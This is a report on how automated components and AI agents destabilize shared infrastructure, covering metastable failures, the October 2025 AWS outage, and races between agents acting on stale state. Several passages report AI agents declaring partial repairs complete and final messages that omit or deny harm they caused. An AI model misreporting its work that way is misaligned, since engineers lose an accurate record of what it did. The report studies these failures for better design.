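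When Cai and colleagues raised the required score from 0.3 to 0.9, the rate of harm fell from 12% to below 2%, but the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80% and recovery fell from 94% to 65%. *ARBITER*, another 2026 design, similarly lets the model propose an action from a fixed list, while separate software handles approval, execution and reversal.

GuardedAct's simulation applies one proposed action to a recording of recent traffic, so it cannot predict what will happen if another agent makes a repair at the same moment.

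### Several agents on one system

None of these experiments had several independent agents repairing one system at once. STRATUS uses several agents, but they work as a team on the same repair, in an order its designers control.

The closest test is in *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran pairs of agents on shared systems. In one pair, a repair agent had to fix services running a faulty version of their software, while a release agent had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one of those services that would later receive a little live traffic. The repair agent listed the affected services before the canary existed, so its list omitted the canary. The release agent copied the faulty version before the repair agent had replaced it. Both reported success, but the canary still had the faulty software and was ready to take traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished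 before the other began, the result would have been correct.

Across ten such pairs, agents working without coordination produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. The researchers chose tasks that would conflict, half of them office tasks, so the figure does not measure how often agents clash in practice. The trials show that capable agents can complete their own tasks and still leave a shared system in a bad state.

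Repairs by other agents may also make diagnosis harder. Clark and colleagues tested how well agents diagnosed problems when disturbances were added, including restarts of unrelated servers. Another agent's repair could look the same from outside. Every agent they tested diagnosed fewer problems correctly with the disturbances, and all tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause.

### Should agents respond before people do?

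Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should handle incidents and, when they get stuck, give an engineer the evidence they have gathered. Companies set their alerts to avoid waking engineers unnecessarily, so weak signs of trouble, such as a 3% rise in response times, don't trigger them. Agents could check thousands of such signs using few resources. Tane also argues that human investigation is now the bottleneck, because agents write code faster than people can work out what it has broken. Tane is building a company based on this proposal.

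Hochstein agrees that agents will probably fix many incidents, but forecasts a complex incident in which agents try to repair the system, fail and make it worse before people join. Those people then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein does not report an actual case.

Tane's and Hochstein's positions are closer on repairs that a person reviews first. Tane wants most investigations to end with a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. Hochstein's scenario is much less likely when a person is involved before the fix takes effect. But Tane also leaves room for automatic fixes, and an overloaded service may need a restart or a cut in traffic before anyone can review code. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the agent recognises that its repair has failed and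 asks for help.

In Incident-Arena, agents carried out only part of the necessary fix in 595 trials on tasks with several faults, and they declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials. An agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to call for help. However, the benchmark did not measure calls for help, and a system that gives the agent an independent check on recovery might do better.

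Engineers who join late may also be unable to rely on the agent's account of what it did. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported incidents in which agents had caused harm. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with the model Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. These were simulations of harmful incidents, so the rates may not apply to ordinary repairs, but they are a good reason to give engineers a separate log of every action the agent took.

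Tane suggests that companies start with a single noisy alert and a read-only agent, and compare the agent's conclusions with those of their engineers for two weeks. This trial could show how well the agent diagnoses problems, but not what it does after one of its own repairs fails.

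## How sound components can form an unstable whole

A retry storm overloads a server, while the cluster manager in the previous section made the number of active workers rise and fall. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that both failures have the same kind of cause. Each component responds to a disturbance in a way that would work if the rest of the system were stable, but its response disturbs another component. The researchers define this situation precisely enough to prove under what conditions such failures are impossible.

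### Components that settle on their own

The theory measures how far each component is from where it should be. A potential function f gives a number for every state x of a component, and it must meet two conditions:

- f(x) = 0 if x is a good state, and f(x) > 0 if it is not.
- If the component's own action takes it from x to x′, then f(x′) ≤ f(x).

A component's own actions therefore never move it further from a good state. Only its environment, which is everything outside it, including users and other components, can do that. A component is stabilizing if there is some condition E on its environment such that, as long as E holds, f eventually reaches zero and stays there.

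For a server that handles C requests per step and has Q requests in its queue, the potential can be max(0, Q − C), the number of requests it cannot handle in the current step. Q alone would not work, because new requests keep arriving and the queue never stays empty.

Several stabilizing components are compatible if they can settle together. One component writes to another if it changes something that the other reads. Compatibility requires an environment condition E such that, for every component j,

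E and (f_i = 0 for every component i that writes to j) ⇝ f_j = 0.

The arrow means that the right side eventually becomes true and stays true while the left side holds. The performance agent and the cost agent in the previous section are incompatible because no number of servers satisfies both. The theory excludes such pairs because they share no good state to return to.

### A cycle in which each can unsettle the next

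An action is destabilizing if, even in a compatible environment, it can raise another component's potential or fail to lower it when it is above zero. A metastable fault is a cycle of components in which each writes to the next through a destabilizing action.

The server and the client program from the retry example form a cycle of two components. Here P is the number of pending requests and K is the cutoff from that example, which equals the spare capacity multiplied by the time between retries.

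| | Server | Client program |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | max(0, Q − C) | max(0, P − K) |
| Settles if | fewer than C requests and retries arrive per step | useful answers outnumber new requests |
| Can unsettle the other by | answering duplicates, which leaves P as high as before | sending retries, which lengthen the queue |

The clients and the server work well together at normal load. When few requests are pending, clients send few retries and the server clears its queue. It then answers new requests before they time out, so few stay pending. But once a backlog forms, the queue can't clear until retries fall, and retries won't fall until the queue clears.

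The definition is broad, because even an action that merely fails to help counts as destabilizing. Many systems that run well for years therefore probably contain a metastable fault.

### Why a failure needs such a cycle

In a metastable failure, the environment stays compatible but some component's potential is above zero again and again, forever. This covers both a permanent overload and an endless oscillation. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that if compatible, stabilizing components have a metastable failure, they also have a metastable fault. The proof assumes that there is no such fault and shows that everything settles:

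1. At least one component is safe from destabilizing actions. If every component had a neighbour that could destabilize it, one could step back from neighbour to neighbour. With finitely many components, the path would eventually return to one it had already visited, and that would be a cycle.
2. The safe component settles. Its own actions never raise its potential, and its neighbours' actions lower it until it reaches zero. (If no component writes to it, compatibility alone guarantees that it settles.)
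3. The settled component now counts as part of the environment for the others. They are still compatible and still have no cycle, so the argument applies again until every component has settled.

The second step also needs a potential that cannot fall by ever smaller amounts. A potential that halved each time would keep falling without reaching zero. Counts of requests or workers meet this condition because they fall by at least one each time they fall.

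A system with a metastable fault may still always recover, so the converse of the theorem is false. Whether the system recovers depends on the order of actions. Both components settle if the server answers enough new requests before it turns to duplicates, but neither settles if duplicates come first. Queues, timers and operating systems influence this order. The remedies in the last two sections, a separate queue for retries and a delayed sleep command, change the order without removing the cycle.

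Sometimes a designer can remove the cycle. In the cache failure described earlier, the application gave up on slow database requests, so it never refilled the cache. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest exempting a few randomly chosen requests in each batch from the timeout. The answers to those requests would always reach the cache eventually, so the number of missing items would keep falling, provided the requests were suitably spread across the items.

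### A cycle that ran through temperature

Based on the theorem, a designer can do a simple check by listing which components write to which and looking for cycles of destabilizing actions. The check covers only the connections the designer has listed, and in the air-conditioning incident from the previous section, the missing connection was heat.

Each component did its job. The thermal manager, the program that put the overheating server to sleep, reduced the work on a hot machine, and the load balancer sent work to a machine that seemed to have room. A diagram of the software would probably have shown that the thermal manager affects the load balancer, since putting a server to sleep changes its apparent load. The load balancer also affected the thermal manager, because work heats a server, but designers rarely include temperature in their models. Without that link, the diagram would have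 shown no cycle, and the check would wrongly have cleared the system.

AI agents can also affect each other through connections that are easy to miss. Two agents that never touch the same server may still share a spending limit or wait for the same person's approval.

### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Agents can form such cycles. Suppose one agent turns on detailed logging when errors rise, and another restarts servers whose disks are full. The logs fill the disks, the restarts cause errors, and the errors lead to more logging. The two agents are compatible, because neither acts when there are no errors and no full disks. The theorem guarantees that a system without a cycle will settle, but this guarantee depends on assumptions that agents often break.

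One assumption is that components acting at once produce the same result as if they had acted one after another in some order. This can fail even in ordinary software. *Garen* (2026) analysed 51 bugs in which cluster-management software worked from inconsistent information. Many remain unresolved, and maintainers often reject proposed fixes that would slow the system down or break compatibility with older versions. The problem may be worse with agents, because minutes can pass between an agent reading something and acting on it. In the previous section, the repair agent and the release agent produced a faulty canary that would not have occurred if either had finished before the other started.

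A designer could treat each tool call as a separate action, since a database can usually process calls as if they came one at a time. The agent's notes from earlier calls then become part of its state. If those notes are out of date, the agent may take an action that moves it away from its goal, which breaks the second condition on f.

The designer must also know which actions each component can take. An agent's choices depend on its instructions, what it has just read and its model version, so its past behaviour is a poor guide. It is safer to assume that the agent may do anything its permissions allow. This analysis stays valid after a model update, as long as separate software enforces the permissions. However, an agent with broad permissions could destabilize almost every component it can reach, so the check would find cycles everywhere. The check is much more informative for agents limited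 to a short list of actions.

Finding a suitable f is harder still. The number of remaining faults would not qualify, because some of the repair agents in the previous section damaged their own repairs. Even a sensible plan can make things worse at first, as when an agent takes a server out of service to upgrade it. The number of steps left in the plan might work as a potential, but only if the agent keeps to the plan. When a component's actions can raise its potential, Farahbakhsh and colleagues recommend dividing the component into smaller units, each with its own potential. It is not obvious how to divide a language model's decisions this way. The researchers also leave open whether every system that recovers by itself has a potential function.

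Finally, the proof assumes that every component keeps acting. A cluster manager runs indefinitely, but an agent may finish its task or run out of budget. If the agent repairing a system stops, the system can stay in a bad state even without a cycle.

### Predicting failures with models and simulations

A cycle may be harmless, so designers also need to find out whether theirs can cause a failure, and under what load. Isaacs and colleagues combine several methods, using those that need fewer resources to decide where to apply those that need more. Their example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Clients time out after 5 seconds and retry up to five times, and the queue holds up to 150 requests.

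One queueing model reduces the system to two numbers, the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. For each pair, the model gives the probability of every possible next change. A plot shows these tendencies as arrows. When both numbers are small, the arrows point towards an empty queue. Beyond about 40 queued requests, with at least 30 waiting to be retried, they point towards a full queue. Each plot takes milliseconds to produce, so an engineer can quickly compare many settings.

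The next method is discrete-event simulation, which follows individual requests and timers. The researchers simulated five minutes at the normal load, ten minutes at 15 requests a second, and another thirty minutes at the normal load. The server did not recover, but it did when they repeated the run with a queue limit of 35. The queueing model had predicted both results. The limit probably matters because the server needs about 15 seconds to clear 150 requests, three times as long as clients wait, but only 3.5 seconds to clear 35. The shorter queue turns more requests away during the surge, but the server can answer most of those it accepts in time.

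The team then built an emulation, which runs on real cloud servers but waits for a set time instead of doing real work. It reproduced the failure with the longer queue. However, the share of retries among requests after the surge was 20% higher than in the simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason. An emulation takes hours, and a stress test of the actual service takes longer. The researchers consider the stress test essential because the other results have little practical value to operators until a test on the real system confirms them.

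The queueing model replaces individual timers with average rates. The resulting errors grow as retries multiply, which is when accuracy matters most. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) reduces these errors by fitting the model to short simulations. In one example, the server could handle 10 requests a second and received 9.5, and clients timed out after 9 seconds. The model matched the simulation closely once the researchers changed its timeout to 10.54 seconds and its arrival rate to 9.43 requests a second.

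A fitted model can also estimate how much load operators need to shed. In this example, the queue was still full ten minutes after a surge ended. The model predicted that the system would recover quickly if arrivals were cut to 8 a second, and a simulation confirmed it.

Arrow plots can miss a failure. Alvaro and colleagues modelled two servers in a row, where the first received 0.5 requests per second and the second could handle 2.8. The plot looked stable at first glance, but the tendencies almost cancelled out in one region. They calculated that the model would take about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to return to its long-run behaviour. They also proved that a full queue in their model always drains eventually, so their theory defines a metastable failure as a state that lasts far longer than the system's normal fluctuations, whereas the definition in the theorem above requires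 trouble that never ends.

Both studies focus on retry storms. Haeberlen and co-authors, several of whom also worked on the theorem, use a more general model that tracks only units of work moving between queues. In their retry example, the server handles 3 requests per round. Once more than 4 are waiting, the excess requests time out and up to 3 copies join the queue in the next round. According to the model's equations, a burst of 8 requests drains away, but after a burst of 10 the queue settles at 7 and stays there even if clients send no new requests, because the server removes 3 requests per round and retries add 3.

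A computer can search such a model exhaustively. It runs two copies with the same inputs, one from the normal starting state and one from a suspect state, and looks for a loop in which their outputs keep differing. The model also predicts less familiar failures, such as oscillations and failures that only a particular sequence of inputs can trigger. But the examples studied are tiny. The retry example has at most 176 combinations of queue lengths, while ten queues that each hold up to 100 requests have about 10²⁰. The researchers have not yet shown how to derive a model from a real data centre.

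Farahbakhsh and colleagues draw their arrow plots from simulated runs instead of a queueing model. They argue that a system's history matters, since two queues of the same length behave differently if one is full of duplicates. Each arrow shows the average of the next states in the runs, so it can hide that the system sometimes recovers and sometimes doesn't.

None of these studies models an AI agent. An engineer could add one by measuring how often it retries or restarts services, but would have to repeat the measurements whenever the model behind the agent changed.

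### What a proof about one controller leaves open

Engineers can also prove that a component behaves correctly before they deploy it. Researchers have done this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing clusters. Kubernetes divides its work among controllers, components that each compare part of the cluster with its desired state and correct any differences.

Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil* (2024), define a property called eventually stable reconciliation. For every description d,

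□( □ desire(d) ⇒ ◇□ match(d) ),

where □ means "from now on, always" and ◇ means "eventually". In words, if the desired state stops changing, the cluster eventually matches it and keeps matching it. A common type of bug shows what this excludes. One controller had to create a network service, then a configuration, then the application. If it crashed after the first step, it found the service when it restarted, assumed that the configuration existed too, and never created it.

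The team wrote three controllers with about the same features as widely used ones and proved that each has this property. Each took one person about two and a half months and needed 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof per line of code. Later tests found one bug, which the proof had missed because the team's description of an outside program was incomplete. The property would also have ruled out 70 bugs that testing tools had found in 16 popular controllers, or 69% of all the bugs those tools found.

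One failed proof revealed an oscillation in a controller for RabbitMQ, a messaging system. The controller could give the network services of two separate installations the same name. It then kept changing the shared service to suit each installation in turn. The official controller had the same bug.

The proofs assume that other controllers eventually stop interfering. For example, a built-in Kubernetes controller may update the same object as the verified controller and get its update in first every time. Sun and colleagues assume that it eventually pauses long enough for the verified controller to make its change. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes metastable failures, because they occur when the interference continues. Proving eventually stable reconciliation therefore shows roughly that a controller is stabilizing. Two controllers with this property could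 still form a metastable fault if each needs the other to stop first.

Other researchers check several controllers together. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) models Kubernetes controllers and events as separate processes and checks every order in which they can act. This addresses the problem directly, because whether a fault causes a failure depends on the order, but the number of orders grows fast. Two controllers that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion, although checking programs can skip many equivalent orders. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026) verifies that a chain of controllers starts the right number of programs. This guarantee holds only if the whole chain is repeatedly connected for long enough to pass messages from one end to the other.

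Most clusters will mix verified and unverified controllers for a long time. *Verification and Testing of Cloud Infrastructure Systems* (Sun, 2025) therefore recommends continued testing, which can catch bugs in how the two interact. Sun's testing tool disturbs a controller's view of the cluster and compares the result with that of an undisturbed run. It found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers.

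An AI agent that manages a cluster directly is much harder to verify than the controllers in *Anvil*, which follow fixed code that always chooses the same next step in the same situation. The proof covers every step. An agent could instead write a controller and prove it correct before anyone runs it. *Transforming the Hybrid Cloud for Emerging AI Workloads* (2024), a research roadmap, calls code and policies written by language models a key challenge for verification and proposes generating code together with its proof. If several agents each added a proven controller to the same cluster, someone would still have to check how the controllers affect one another.

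## How actions based on stale information damage shared state

The theorem in the previous section assumes that components acting at the same time produce the same result as if they had taken turns. This assumption can fail when a component acts on stale information, meaning a reading of shared state that was true when taken but is false by the time the component acts. The usual cause is a check-then-act race, in which one agent reads the state and another changes it before the first agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

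### Two agents and one configuration file

Suppose a service's configuration file holds a timeout and the address of the service's database. Agent A has to raise the timeout, and agent B has to move the service to a new database. Each agent reads the file, prepares a new version and writes the whole file back.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | File afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | reads the file | | old database, 5 s timeout |
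| 10 s | | reads the file | old database, 5 s timeout |
| 20 s | | writes the new address | new database, 5 s timeout |
| 40 s | | shuts down the old database | new database, 5 s timeout |
| 60 s | writes the longer timeout | | old database, 10 s timeout |

After a minute, the service is trying to reach a database that is no longer running. Agent A had no reason to change the address, so it copied the one it had read at the start and overwrote B's change. Database researchers call this a lost update. Both changes would have survived if either agent had finished before the other began. Reading the file again at 59 seconds would probably have saved B's change too, but B could still have written during the last second. To rule out a lost update completely, A's write must fail if the file has changed since A read it.

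Ordinary programs lose updates in the same way. *TOKI* (2026) tested this on the PostgreSQL database with up to 16 simultaneous writers and 30 runs per setting. At the read committed isolation level, a writer overwrote another's saved change in every run with two or more writers. Two stricter levels prevented this by letting one writer finish and aborting the others, including 15 of the 16 writers in the largest test. An ordinary program can redo aborted work in milliseconds, but an AI agent may lose several minutes of reasoning.

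### The AWS outage of October 2025: an emptied DNS record

A race condition between ordinary components started one of the largest cloud outages of recent years. The outage began late on 19 October 2025 in AWS's Northern Virginia region, lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and disrupted thousands of websites and apps. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three main periods of trouble, affecting its database service, virtual machines and load balancers. All times below are Pacific time.

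The database service, DynamoDB, supports many other AWS services. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. The DNS Planner monitors DynamoDB's load balancers and regularly produces a plan that lists which ones to use and the share of traffic each should get. Each of three DNS Enactors picks up the latest plan and applies it to DynamoDB's endpoints one at a time. Endpoints are the names that programs connect to. AWS runs the Enactors independently in three zones so that updates continue if one fails.

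Before an Enactor starts, it checks once that its plan is newer than the one last applied. This is normally enough, because applying a plan is quick. On 19 October it was not:

1. One Enactor ran into unusually long delays and had to retry its update on several endpoints.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
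4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address for the endpoint.

From 11:48 PM, programs that looked up DynamoDB's regional name got an empty record and could not connect.

Each component was following its rules. The Planner kept its plans current, the slow Enactor kept retrying as designed, and the clean-up removed an old plan. The Enactors made each update as a transaction, so two of them could not leave an endpoint with a mixture of plans, but the transaction did not recheck which plan was newer. The old plan by itself would probably have done little harm, since a later one could have replaced it. The damage came when the clean-up deleted that plan, apparently based only on its age.

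The empty record persisted because deleting the active plan left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan. This first phase had no feedback loop. Engineers identified the DNS problem by 12:38 AM and restored all the records by 2:25 AM. Customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes, as old DNS answers stored on their machines expired. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before turning them back on.

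The written summary doesn't answer some of the questions Gergely asked in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, such as why one Enactor had become so slow and whether this had happened before. AWS engineer Craig Howard later gave more detail in a talk. According to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the Enactors used DNS text records as locks, and unusual delays in acquiring them led to a race among three Enactors, though the written summary mentions only two. The locks were meant to stop the Enactors from interfering with each other, but the delays in acquiring them helped make the check stale.

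### The second phase: leases that expired too soon

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, did not recover when DynamoDB did. A component called the Droplet Workflow Manager controls EC2's physical servers and holds a lease on each one. The lease expires unless the manager completes a check of the server every few minutes. This keeps the manager's record consistent with the server's actual state. EC2 does not start new virtual machines on a server without a valid lease, which is a sensible precaution when that record may be out of date.

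The checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed during the first phase and the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines that were already running kept working. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 AM, the manager began to renew leases across the region. It had so many servers to process that attempts timed out before it could finish them, and it queued more work to retry them. AWS calls the result "congestive collapse".

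The long queue caused timeouts, and the timeouts made the queue longer. This feedback loop continued after its trigger, the loss of DynamoDB, had ended, so it fits the definition of a metastable failure. It resembles a retry storm, except that the manager created the repeated work itself.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts helped because they cleared the queues of work that the manager could not have finished in time. By 5:28 AM the manager had leases on all the servers.

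Network Manager, which sends network settings to virtual machines, then had hours of delayed changes to process and slowed down from 6:21 AM. Engineers reduced its load, and delays returned to normal by 10:36 AM. They then gradually removed the limits on requests, and EC2 had fully recovered by 1:50 PM. AWS said it would add tests of the lease manager's recovery process and make the systems that distribute EC2's settings limit incoming work according to queue length.

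### The third phase: health checks that removed working capacity

The delays in network settings also affected AWS's Network Load Balancer service. A separate subsystem regularly checks the load balancers and the machines behind them, and removes from DNS any that fail. From 5:30 AM, customers saw more connection errors because this subsystem was bringing new virtual machines into use before their network settings had fully arrived. Some healthy load balancers and machines then failed checks, and the subsystem removed them and put them back when the next check passed. Removing a machine that fails a check is normally right, but here the result was often wrong within one round of checks.

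The changing results gave the subsystem more work, which slowed it down. The delayed checks triggered an automatic failover, which took a zone's capacity out of use for load balancers that spanned several zones. More connections failed wherever the remaining capacity was too small for the traffic. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and at 9:36 AM engineers turned off the automatic failover, which restored the healthy capacity and ended the errors. They turned the failover back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover.

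Feedback clearly made the third phase worse, but that phase may not have been metastable. Engineers stopped it an hour before the network delays ended, so nobody knows whether it would have outlasted the delays.

Other automatic repairs depended on EC2 to supply new machines. Redshift, the company's data-warehouse service, is designed to replace servers whose credentials have expired. Because EC2 could not launch replacements, some Redshift clusters got stuck halfway through and customers could not query them. Operators restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than a day after DynamoDB recovered.

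muratbuffalo's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) calls the DNS defect "only the trigger" and attributes the scale of the outage to deeper weaknesses. The lease manager supports this view, since any long enough loss of DynamoDB would probably have overwhelmed it. Rechecking the plan at the moment of writing would have prevented this outage, but the weakness in the lease manager would have remained.

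### AI agents wait longer between reading and acting

None of the components in the AWS outage was an AI agent, but AI agents are more exposed to the same kind of race because a language model has to process what it has read before it acts. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts this delay at seconds to minutes, compared with milliseconds for tool calls.

A simple model shows how much the delay matters. If other agents change a file at random, at an average rate of λ, the chance that a reading is out of date after a time t is

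1 − e^(−λt).

If a file changes every ten minutes on average, the chance that it has changed since an agent read it is about 0.002% after ten milliseconds, 9.5% after a minute and 39% after five minutes. Many of those changes will be unrelated to the agent's task. Still, an AI agent can be slow enough in normal operation to cause the kind of race that required an unusually slow Enactor at AWS.

Messages between agents can go stale too. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which one agent sends a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. They argue that many failures that look like poor communication are really race conditions of this kind.

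In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for opportunities for such races in 66 tasks involving banking, chat, travel and office work. They judged that 56 of the tasks included an action that relied on an earlier reading which could have changed. Because this counts only opportunities, it does not show how often an agent would go wrong. In the chat tasks, an agent using GPT-4o averaged 1.7 seconds between two dependent calls. Combining the calls into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. This only works when ordinary code can make the decision between the two calls.

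In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how ten open-source browser agents handled state changes on nine purpose-built web pages and five real websites. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it. Other changes included advertisements that moved a button and login codes that expired. Every agent failed with at least one of the three types of change: layout, data or expiry. Agents that clicked on a named page element often coped with a new layout, while those that clicked on a screen position did not. Neither method helped with changed prices or expired codes.

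The researchers' remedy monitors the page while the model is reasoning and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the gap between the last check of the page and the action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. On a busy shared system, where something relevant changes every few seconds, an agent that stops at each change might rarely get to act.

### Old readings stay in the agent's context

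An agent's context, the text its model works from, normally only grows, so a value the agent read early in a task stays there uncorrected until the agent reads it again or receives a message about the change. Even a new reading may not be enough. In the canary trial described earlier, Lyu and colleagues found that the repair agent's final check listed the new canary, but the agent decided the canary was outside the incident it had been asked to fix.

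Models are also poor at judging when to look information up again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in 76 settings, from stock prices to published regulations, varying the time before the user's last question. People judged whether an assistant should look the answer up again or rely on what it already had, and the models were scored on how well they matched these judgements, with random guessing getting 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Most models looked things up more often when they had timestamps, including when people thought it unnecessary.

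A general reminder that time had passed made almost no difference. Detailed examples helped a few reasoning models, and extra training on such cases greatly improved several small ones. Newer models may do better than those tested. The questions came from a single user's conversation, so the test does not cover agents that must guess what other agents have been doing.

Agents can also overlook evidence already available to them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model classified the mistakes, which included many kinds besides stale readings.

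### Repeated actions may differ from the original

An agent may reword a request when it repeats it, and the server then treats it as new. Wang and colleagues point out that rewording can also defeat the keys that ordinary programs use to identify duplicates, because a key derived from the first version may not match one derived from the second. Suppose an agent asks for a virtual machine called "test", gets no reply and then asks for "test-2". If the first request succeeded, the agent now has two machines and may know about only one.

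Some actions are safer to repeat than others. Setting a value twice has the same effect as setting it once, as long as no other agent changes it between the two writes, but adding an entry twice leaves a duplicate.

Repeated actions can also determine which of two agents achieves its goal. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent whose goal is to delete a virtual machine permanently and another whose goal is to replace it. If the replacing agent deletes the machine first, the other agent gets an error, keeps trying, and eventually deletes the replacement. If the other agent deletes the machine first, the replacing agent sees that it is gone and creates a new one. The outcome depends on timing, and neither agent learns the other's goal. More recent readings would not settle this, because the two goals conflict.

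### How often agents act on stale state

The measured rate of writes based on stale values depends heavily on the task. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o on three kinds of shared work. In 1% of sessions on one kind, 35% on another and 100% on the third, agents wrote results based on a value that had since changed. Khan designed the 1% task to produce few conflicts and the 100% task to produce many, so none of the figures is an estimate for real use.

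In separate experiments for *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had agents plan data systems together while reading and writing shared notes. Without version checks, 590 of 639 writes came from agents with an outdated view of the notes. With checks that rejected such writes, none of the 638 writes came from agents with an outdated view. In another test, four agents wrote to the same item at once, and one silently overwrote another's work in all 20 trials.

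Acting on stale information did not always make the result worse. When each agent wrote its own part and only read the others', a language model judge found the combined result coherent every time, whether the agents had read fresh or stale versions. When all the agents wrote to one shared text, the judge found contradictions in 100% of the texts with version checks and 85.6% of those without, because the checks preserved every contribution, including contradictory ones. Counting stale writes can therefore greatly overstate the damage.

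Khan reproduced the underlying bug, a silent lost update, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, using a test from the project itself. But Khan had no records of such races harming a deployed system, and described finding them as an open research question. Such races are hard to find because the write succeeds and nothing reports an error. To reveal one, a log would also have to show what each agent had relied on. The server in the S-Bus experiments could detect only 26% of the items that agents referred to in a single step, since agents often used what they had read earlier.

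Cloud services catch some conflicts. Li and colleagues replayed six operations from three sessions on Microsoft's Azure cloud. All six succeeded when run one at a time, taking 33.0 seconds. Running them in parallel wherever the order of requests allowed cut the time to 18.3 seconds, but Azure rejected one because another operation was already changing the same network. A coordinator that accounted for this conflict completed all six in 25.6 seconds. This was a single small test of recorded operations, with no AI agent deciding what to do after the rejection.

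### Telling agents that something has changed

Lyu and colleagues compare remedies most directly. Without coordination, their pairs of agents produced a correct result in 13% of trials. A trial counted as correct only if the final state matched what the two agents would have produced by running one after the other, in either order. The agents used DeepSeek v4 flash, and each of the ten pairs ran ten times with each method.

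Locks, which make one agent wait while another uses an item, saved almost no time compared with running the agents one after the other. The agents read so widely at the start that each often held a lock on something the other needed, and they averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. Discarding an agent's work and restarting it after a conflict was slower than running them one after the other and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

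The researchers' own method sends an agent a message when something it has read changes, and lets the agent decide what to repair. It also sets an order for the agents in advance and reverses writes that arrive out of order. The method was 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 15% more tokens. In the canary trial, the release agent learned that the repair agent had replaced the faulty version, and corrected its canary with a single change. The whole repair took 6.4 seconds.

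Agents misjudged whether a message mattered to them in only 5 of 100 trials, whereas the agents in Wang and colleagues' failed runs usually ignored the evidence against their mistakes. This is partly because Wang and colleagues looked only at failures. A message that names the changed item and its new value is also much easier to use than a contradiction somewhere in a long record. With more agents, though, each could receive many more messages, because the number of pairs in which the earlier agent's changes can affect the later one rises from 1 with two agents to 190 with twenty.

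## How code changes that work alone fail together

A coding agent also starts from a version of the program that can go out of date while it works. Developers often run several agents at once by giving each its own copy of the code and merging the results afterwards. Git, the most widely used program for this, stops and reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines, but it does not check whether the merged program works. Two changes can therefore merge without a reported conflict and still behave wrongly together, which is called a semantic conflict.

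### A cache and a bulk update

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that keeps prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache to make reading prices faster. It also changes the existing function for updating a price, so that each update deletes the cached copy. Agent B, which cannot see A's work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database. That is correct in the program B started from, which has no cache. Git merges the two patches (sets of code changes) without complaint, and the merged program then returns an old price:

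| Step | Database | Cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | empty | |
| Read the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| Read the price again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

A's patch added a rule that every price update must clear the cached copy, and B's function breaks that rule. A reviewer who read either patch alone would find nothing wrong with it.

Tests can miss the problem too. Suppose B's test updates prices and then reads them. It passes even in the merged program, because the cache is still empty when it reads them. The test would fail if it also read a price before updating it, but B had no reason to include that read.

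Other semantic conflicts are easier to notice. If one agent renames a function and another adds code that calls it by the old name, the merged program stops with an error when it reaches that call.

### Testing each patch alone and together

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure such conflicts. They take two patches that agents wrote separately and run the same tests three times: on each patch alone and on the merged code. If F_A and F_B are the sets of tests that fail with each patch alone, and F_AB is the set that fails after the merge, the measure of interference is

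Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|,

the number of tests that fail only when the patches are combined. A pair counts only if each patch passes the tests for its own task. Several failing tests may come from a single defect, so the researchers also report whether Δ is above zero.

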